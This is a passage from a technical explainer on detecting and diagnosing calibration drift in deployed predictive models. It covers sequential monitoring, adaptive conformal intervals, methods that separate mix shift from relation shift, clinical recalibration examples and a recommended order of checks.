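Late outcomes also complicate betting, because forecasts for overlapping periods have related PIT values even if the model is perfect. Arnold and colleagues split three-day forecasts into three interleaved series, bet on each separately and average the results. To keep the false alarm rate within 5%, the threshold for the average of the highest capital each series has reached so far must rise from 20 to about 60. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the threshold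 for a lead time of k steps as 20 × e × ln(k), where e is about 2.718.

When true outcomes are scarce because they are expensive to collect, a second model can guess the missing ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small sample of true outcomes to correct for errors in the guesses. Suppose a deployed model's average Brier score is 0.20 on unlabelled cases, using guessed outcomes. On the labelled cases, the score is 0.21 with guessed outcomes and 0.26 with true ones. The guesses make the model look better than it is by 0.05, so the corrected estimate is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, but good guesses make it more precise. The method raises an alarm when the average score since deployment is clearly worse than the original score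 plus a tolerance.

In their experiments, each step had one true outcome and 15 guessed ones. The gains over using only the true outcomes were modest:

| Task | Error exceeds the limit | Alarm with true outcomes only | Alarm with guesses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Answering increasingly hard questions | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

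Most of the delay remained, even though the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

The method requires some true outcomes at every step, a loss with known limits, and labelled cases that come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. The last condition often fails when outcomes are late. A hospital learns of a death on the day it happens but has to wait 28 days to confirm a survival, so the first outcomes to arrive from any week's patients are mostly deaths. The method suits settings where an expert can immediately label a random sample of cases.

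It also monitors average loss rather than calibration. A calibrated model that gives every case a 10% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.09. If the cases become harder to predict and the model correctly gives each a 50% chance, the expected score rises to 0.25. That could trigger an alarm even though the model is still calibrated.

### Intervals that correct themselves

Adaptive conformal inference uses each outcome to adjust the next interval instead of to test the model. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with a conformal interval, whose width comes from past residuals, and change the miss rate it aims for:

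next level = current level + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the permitted miss rate, such as 10%, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The paper's experiments used a step size γ of 0.005. With α at 10%, a miss then lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. A lower level gives a wider interval. With a larger step size, the intervals adapt faster to changes, but their widths fluctuate more.

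This rule brings long-run coverage to 90% for any data and any model. The level can't drift far below 0, because the interval is then infinite and can't miss, which pushes the level back up. It can't drift far above 1, because the interval is then empty and always misses, which pushes the level back down. Each miss lowers the level by one fixed amount and each hit raises it by another, so the level can stay within these limits only if there are about nine hits for every miss in the long run. With a step size of 0.005, coverage is guaranteed to be within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 forecasts and within 1.8 points after 10,000, though it is usually much closer.

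Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They highlighted four because intervals with a fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12. One of the four was Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that nearly collapsed in 2008. The fixed-level intervals failed during the crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year periods, stayed within the range expected from chance. In *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026), a newer method designed for drift produced no narrower intervals than adaptive conformal inference once both had suitable step sizes.

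Late outcomes slow the correction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that when outcomes arrive ten steps late, the rule splits into ten separate sequences that take turns. Each gets a tenth of the updates, so the coverage guarantee needs about ten times as many forecasts to become equally tight. They also compare the delay with the errors' memory, meaning how long past errors stay informative. If a volatile regime typically lasts five days and outcomes take ten, the intervals will often widen after the regime has ended. In their simulations, the ratio of delay to memory explained interval quality well when the errors themselves persisted from step to step, but less well when only their volatility did.

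Because the rule forces coverage towards 90%, coverage is no longer evidence that the model is working. A fault shows up instead as wider intervals, because the rule widens them to maintain coverage.

Suppose a model's residuals are normal and their standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2. To cover 90% of outcomes, the interval has to widen from ±1.645 to ±3.29. Only 0.1% of the old residuals are that large, so a method that still uses them has to lower its level from 10% to about 0.1%, which takes at least 22 misses. If the method uses a rolling window, new residuals gradually replace the old ones and the level returns to 10%. By then both the level and the coverage look normal, but the intervals are twice as wide as before.

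An analyst therefore needs to monitor both the level, which shows whether the method is currently correcting for something, and the interval width, which shows the lasting loss of precision. Recording the intervals that the model would have issued without adjustment also helps, because their coverage still shows when the model's own uncertainty estimates are no longer accurate.

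## What a loss of calibration reveals about drift

An alarm shows that a model has lost calibration, but not what changed. Two kinds of drift can cause this. A mix shift changes how often each kind of case occurs, for example by making volatile days more common, but what the model learned about each kind still holds. Researchers call this covariate shift when the model's inputs define the kinds of case. A relation shift, or concept shift, changes the distribution of outcomes for cases with the same inputs, so some of what the model learned is out of date.

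### Two ways to fall from 90% to 81%

Model A's intervals cover 96% of calm cases and 66% of volatile ones, or 90% overall when 20% of cases are volatile. Overall coverage falls to 81% if the volatile share rises to 50% and coverage in each regime stays the same. It also falls to 81% if the volatile share stays at 20% but coverage of volatile cases drops to 21%. Volatile coverage would drop that far if volatile residuals averaged +3 instead of zero, or if their standard deviation rose from 1.72 to about 6.2.

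The overall figure is the same in both cases, but counting misses by regime separates them.

| Misses in 1,000 forecasts | Calm | Volatile | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 32 of 800 | 68 of 200 | 100 |
| More volatile cases | 20 of 500 | 170 of 500 | 190 |
| Lower coverage of volatile cases | 32 of 800 | 158 of 200 | 190 |

The group miss rates stay at 4% and 34% when only the number of volatile cases increases, but the volatile miss rate rises to 79% when coverage of those cases gets worse.

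Often both things change at once. If segment g has share w and coverage c before the change, and share w′ and coverage c′ after it, then

change in coverage = Σ (w′ − w) × c + Σ w′ × (c′ − c)

The first sum is the effect of the changed shares at the old coverage, and the second is the effect of the changed coverage at the new shares. If the volatile share rises to 35% and volatile coverage falls to 40%, overall coverage drops by 13.6 percentage points, to 76.4%. By this formula, 4.5 points of the drop come from the changed shares and 9.1 from the changed coverage within segments.

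An analyst could equally well measure the effect of the changed coverage at the old shares and the effect of the changed shares at the new coverage. The split is then 8.4 points for the shares and 5.2 for coverage. The two orders give different splits because the additional volatile cases are also covered less often, and that part of the loss belongs to both changes. Neither order is more correct, so an analyst who reports a split should state which order was used.

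### Regimes that nobody recorded

Segment counts can be used to detect changes in mix only among recorded segments. Suppose the volatile segment contains two unrecorded states, with coverage of 75% in the first and 15% in the second. If the second state makes up 15% of the segment, the segment's coverage is 0.85 × 75% + 0.15 × 15% = 66%. If the second state grows to 90% of the segment, coverage falls to 0.10 × 75% + 0.90 × 15% = 21%.

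Nothing changed within either state, so this is a mix shift. But the counts by regime are the same as those in the last row of the table, where the cause was a relation shift. Collecting more forecasts wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same number of misses in each segment. Only a variable that distinguishes the two states could do that. Whether a change counts as mix shift or relation shift therefore depends on which variables the data include.

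If the analyst widens the volatile segment's intervals until they cover 90% of outcomes, the correction will work only while the second state dominates. If that state shrinks back to 15% of the segment, the intervals will be much too wide. Earlier records may hint at the problem, because if each hidden state tends to last for several days, misses within the volatile segment would have clustered even before coverage fell.

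### DISDE and the inputs that both periods share

Segments are also coarse, because a model may have dozens of recorded inputs and these can change within a segment. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced DISDE, which uses all the inputs at once to split the change in average loss from an old dataset to a new one into parts. The loss can be any penalty calculated case by case, so an analyst can split a change in coverage by scoring each outcome 1 if it falls outside its interval and 0 if it falls inside.

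Old and new outcomes are comparable only for inputs that occur in both datasets. DISDE therefore constructs a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If an input has density p in the old data and q in the new data, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). The change in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

- mix shift from old to shared inputs, measured with the old outcomes
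- relation shift, which is the new loss minus the old loss on the shared inputs
- mix shift from shared to new inputs, measured with the new outcomes.

To estimate these terms, the analyst trains a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a case is old or new. If the two datasets are the same size, the analyst weights each old case by its predicted probability of being new and each new case by its predicted probability of being old. Cases that clearly belong to one period therefore get little weight.

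In the example where both the volatile share and volatile coverage changed, 26% of the shared distribution is volatile. The three terms are 1.9, 6.8 and 4.9 percentage points, for a total of 13.6. The 6.8 points for relation shift fall between the 5.2 and 9.1 points from the two simpler calculations, because the shared distribution lies between the old mix and the new one.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each term accounted for.

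| Old data → new data | Mix, old to shared | Relation | Mix, shared to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to age 25 → general population | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to age 25 → general population | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The first experiment shows the hidden-state problem in real data. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. Because the researchers had left education out of the inputs, this difference appeared as a relation shift. When they added education and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%, even though all the training data came from West Virginia.

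In the second experiment, almost all the loss came from people unlike any in the training data, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third, the training data included some older people, and giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues associate the old-to-shared term with reweighting and the shared-to-new term with collecting new data. The third experiment doesn't fit that rule well, since reweighting worked even though the shared-to-new term was larger. They acknowledge that the division between the two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

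In an experiment with satellite images, the split between mix shift and relation shift depended heavily on how the inputs were represented. Two neural networks classified land use in the same images, and both were about 7 points less accurate on images from 2016 onward than on those from before 2013. DISDE used each network's own internal features as the inputs. For a standard network, it attributed nearly all of the loss to mix shift. The other network had learned features that made old and new images hard to tell apart, and DISDE attributed 5.3 points of its loss to relation shift.

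### SHIFT and the groups that got worse

DISDE explains only the average loss. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test for affected subgroups directly. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. The analyst chooses the smallest subgroup that matters, such as 5% of cases, and the smallest loss of performance worth finding.
2. On one part of the data, SHIFT estimates how the expected loss has changed for different inputs and selects a subgroup that seems to have got worse.
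3. On the rest of the data, it tests whether the loss in that subgroup exceeds the chosen minimum. Mix shift and relation shift have separate tests.
4. If a test finds such a subgroup, SHIFT checks whether a change in one variable, or a small set of variables, is enough to explain the loss.

In step 4, the null hypothesis is that a variable explains the loss, which is the reverse of the usual test. SHIFT keeps every variable for which it can't reject that hypothesis. With little data it rules out few variables, so a long list of candidates may just mean that the sample is small.

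In one simulation, the relation changed for about 8% of cases and overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of samples, while two general-purpose tests detected it in 26% and 6%. SHIFT also ignores harmless changes. Unlike the comparison methods, it did not flag a variable that had shifted but hardly affected the outcome.

Singh and colleagues then examined a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. Demographic variables were enough to explain the drop. The researchers corrected the model only for that subgroup, using only those variables, and compared it with a model retrained on everything. The comparison measured how often each model gave a random person with public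 insurance a higher probability than a random person without it.

The original model did so 69.2% of the time, the fully retrained model 73.0% and the model with the targeted correction 74.8%. The confidence intervals of the last two overlap, so the targeted correction may not be better overall. Full retraining seemed to harm one small subgroup, for which the figure was 41.8% with full retraining and 66.4% with the targeted correction. That comparison is also uncertain, because the intervals extend about 17 points or more on either side and the researchers chose the subgroup because retraining seemed to have hurt it.

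### SGShift and the features behind a relation shift

If the relation has changed, the obvious approach is to train one model on the old data and another on the new data, then compare them. But with few new outcomes, the second model is noisy, and so is the difference. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, instead keep the old model and estimate only a correction to it. For a yes-or-no outcome, their method, SGShift, fits

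new log-odds = old model's log-odds + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

to the new outcomes, with a penalty that sets most of the δs to zero. The features whose δs remain are the ones whose relation to the outcome appears to have changed. If δ is −1 for respiratory failure, a patient with that condition whose old risk was 50% now gets 27%.

With this simple version, a permanent fault in the old model can look like a change. If the old model always overstated the risk for older patients, the correction will include age even though nothing has shifted. The SGShift-A variant therefore fits one correction to both periods and a further correction to the new period alone. The SGShift-K variant is designed to avoid selecting features by chance. For every feature, it adds an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no relation of its own to the outcome. It selects a real feature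 only if its δ is clearly larger than its copy's.

To test the method, Lyu and colleagues introduced relation shifts into three medical datasets. The score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a shifted feature above an unshifted one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The figures are for the harder settings, where the model under test was a different type from the one that generated the outcomes.

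| Dataset | Features shifted | Best alternative | SGShift | SGShift-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | Few | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Diabetes readmission | Most | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisation | Few | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisation | Most | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Hospital costs | Few | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Hospital costs | Most | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

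SGShift-K did well even when most features had shifted, which its design doesn't assume. On the hospital cost data, it found more than half of the shifted features from 100 new cases and over 85% from 500, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. But a method that ranks features well can still miss most of the shifted ones when the selection rule is strict. When the researchers limited the expected share of false discoveries, SGShift-K found 91% of the few shifted features in the cost data but only 21% in the diabetes data.

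Lyu and colleagues also compared real COVID-19 patients diagnosed before 2022 with patients diagnosed in January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading. The top-ranked feature was respiratory failure, which had become a weaker predictor of hospitalisation. This fits other evidence that Omicron affected the lungs less than the Delta variant did. The label again depends on the data, because much of the same change might have counted as a mix shift if the model's inputs had included each patient's variant.

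### What the three methods assume

| | DISDE | SHIFT | SGShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | How much of the loss comes from each kind of shift | A subgroup that got worse, and variables that could explain it | Features whose relation to the outcome changed |
| Overlap of old and new inputs | Needed, since it compares relations only on shared inputs | New cases must resemble some old ones | Not needed to run, but elsewhere the correction includes the old model's extrapolation errors |
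| Main further assumption | A classifier can estimate how the inputs differ | Estimates of the loss and the input mix are accurate enough | A simple correction to a few features describes the change well |

All three need outcomes from the new period, and none can identify an unrecorded state. If volatile coverage fell from 66% to 21% because of the hidden states, DISDE would attribute all 9 points of the overall loss to relation shift, and SHIFT would probably flag the volatile cases. Both results would be right given the recorded variables, but neither would show that the states themselves hadn't changed.

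SGShift is also limited for work on intervals because it corrects only the expected outcome. If residuals became more spread out but still averaged zero, it would have nothing to correct. The published experiments with all three methods measured accuracy or similar scores, not coverage, so their results are encouraging but don't show how well the methods would explain a loss of calibration.

### Clinical models that still rank patients well

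*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the calibration of EuroSCORE, a clinical model that predicts mortality, drifted across 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. At the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its C-index, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

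These figures suggest both kinds of shift occurred. EuroSCORE's formula was fixed, so its average prediction could rise only if the patients' recorded characteristics changed. Patients were older on average, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Yet mortality fell from 73% of the predicted level to 37%, probably in large part because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. Those improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate, which could have changed the mix of patients in ways the score doesn't record.

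Van Calster and colleagues report a similar pattern in US veterans' hospitals, where Davis and colleagues trained models to predict kidney injury using admissions from 2003, then tracked their performance until 2012. The C-index stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk, whether it was a logistic regression, a random forest or a neural network. Over that period, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more of them had diabetes or cancer.

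A model can lose calibration and still rank patients well, because a change in the general level of risk doesn't affect their order. If everyone's odds are halved, a 50% risk becomes 33% and a 10% risk becomes 5%, but the first patient still has the higher risk. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated a yearly event rate that fell from 5% to 2%, or rose to 8%, while the effect of each predictor stayed the same. In the final period, the C-index averaged 0.81 whether or not the researchers had updated the model. Without updates, the calibration intercept moved further from zero each quarter, while the slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. Re-estimating the baseline risk every quarter was enough to correct the intercept.

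Recalibration wasn't enough in another scenario from the same study, in which patients started to receive a new treatment that the original model didn't include. When each quarter's data came from new patients, the original model's calibration intercept was between −0.58 and −1.18 in the last three quarters. Recalibrating every quarter brought it to between −0.25 and −0.33, and refitting with the treatment as a predictor brought it to within 0.02 of zero. The original model had also become worse at ranking patients by risk, which recalibrating the baseline can't fix.

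A stable C-index is therefore a reason to try recalibration first, but recalibrating the intercept alone may not be enough. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a thyroid cancer model with a C-index of nearly 0.90 at a new site but a calibration slope of only 0.30, so its probabilities were far too extreme. A lower C-index doesn't prove relation shift either, because the C-index also falls when patients are more alike and so harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models in which this similarity explained about a third of the fall in median C-index, from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data.

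Tanner and colleagues also updated a model of COVID-19 deaths using the health records of a million people in the United Kingdom. After the model was recalibrated on data from August to October 2020, its calibration intercept for the following winter was 3.16, which means roughly 24 times as many deaths as predicted. The original model's intercept was 0.56. Refitted models did much better, with intercepts of −0.04 and −0.01. Unlike the recalibrated model, they included the local infection rate, which reflects the phase of the epidemic. But in the next period the original model did better than any of the updated ones.

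Even a full replacement can drift or start out miscalibrated. *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* reports that EuroSCORE II, the successor to EuroSCORE, drew on data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* found that EuroSCORE II ranked 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital better than the original did, but concluded that the new model understated mortality. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the study compared a median predicted risk of 1.6% with an observed rate of 2.4%. When a few patients have very high risks, the median is lower than the average, so it can fall below the observed rate even if every prediction is right.

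### Changes in measurement

A model can lose calibration even when neither the cases nor the outcomes have changed. Suppose a model uses a temperature sensor to forecast electricity demand, and the sensor starts to read two degrees too high. Recorded temperatures rise, which looks like a mix shift. Demand on days recorded as 22 degrees is now the demand typical of 20 degrees, which looks like a relation shift. Retraining the model would adapt it to the faulty sensor, and its forecasts would go wrong again once somebody repaired the sensor.

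Singh and colleagues found a case like this when they moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall and by 15.4 in one subgroup. SHIFT ranked the number of emergency department visits as the top explanation for both kinds of shift. When one variable explains both, its definition may have changed, so the researchers compared how the two hospitals had extracted it and found that the methods differed. After they corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer detected a significant loss from mix shift in any subgroup.

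Changes in how predictors are measured are a common cause of miscalibration in medicine. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found this in nine real examples. Even more careful measurement can harm calibration if the model was trained on less careful measurements. In one ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. Clinicians who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

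A model's predictions can depend on the equipment used to collect its data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with a C-index of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, the C-index fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. New scanners could therefore change the predictions at a hospital even if its patients stayed the same.

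### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

People usually act on forecasts, and their actions can make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of readmission without extra care. The hospital arranges follow-up visits for everyone above 15%, and the visits prevent half of the readmissions. 100 patients return instead of 200, so the model appears to overstate the risk by 10 percentage points.

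If the analyst recalibrates the model to 10%, these patients fall below the threshold and lose their visits, and 200 of them return. The model now appears to understate the risk. Each recalibration would fit the latest outcomes but mispredict the next ones, because the forecast could refer to the risk with or without a visit. The hospital needs the risk without a visit to decide who should get one.

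*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating an algorithm called T-MACS, points out that putting a model into practice changes the mix of cases and the relation between predictors and outcomes. Staff may also measure a predictor more carefully once a model uses it, which changes the data. Outcomes alone can't show how much of an apparent error comes from the response to the forecast, because nobody observes what would have happened without that response. Recording who received which intervention helps, but treated and untreated patients usually differ in other ways. Where it is ethical, a randomly chosen group whose care doesn't depend on the forecast would give a cleaner comparison.

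### An order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, along with those whose neglect would spoil the later ones.

1. Check whether the data still mean the same thing. Compare definitions, sensors, extraction code and missing values before and after the change, and do the same for the outcomes. If something has changed, repair the data and recompute the forecasts before judging the model. Recalibrating or retraining at this point would build the fault into the model.

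2. Find out whether anyone acts on the forecasts or has introduced a new intervention. If so, record the intervention and decide whether the forecast should describe outcomes with or without it. Until then, a gap between forecasts and outcomes is not a reason to recalibrate.

3. Count shares and misses by segment. If only the shares have changed, the model's faults within segments are old ones that now affect more cases. Recalibrating each segment separately can correct them if there are enough outcomes. If the new cases are rare in the old data, give the similar old cases more weight and retrain. If the old data contain nothing like them, collect more data.

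4. If performance has changed within segments, look at its form. When ranking is stable, the calibration slope is still close to 1 and only the intercept has moved, recalibrate on recent outcomes. When the slope has changed too, recalibrate both. When ranking has got worse or particular features have changed their effect, retrain. Retraining needs far more outcomes than recalibration. In one of Tanner and colleagues' scenarios, which combined a new treatment with a rare condition, they could refit the model on only 5% to 32% of the smaller datasets. With so few outcomes, a correction to a handful of features is a reasonable compromise.

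5. If the relation has changed and no recorded variable explains why, look for one that nobody recorded. People who know the field may be able to suggest it, as with education in the employment example. Collecting that variable for existing cases can be cheaper than gathering enough new cases to retrain. Recalibration can serve in the meantime, but the analyst should keep the old version and continue to score both, because a hidden state that has become common can become rare again.
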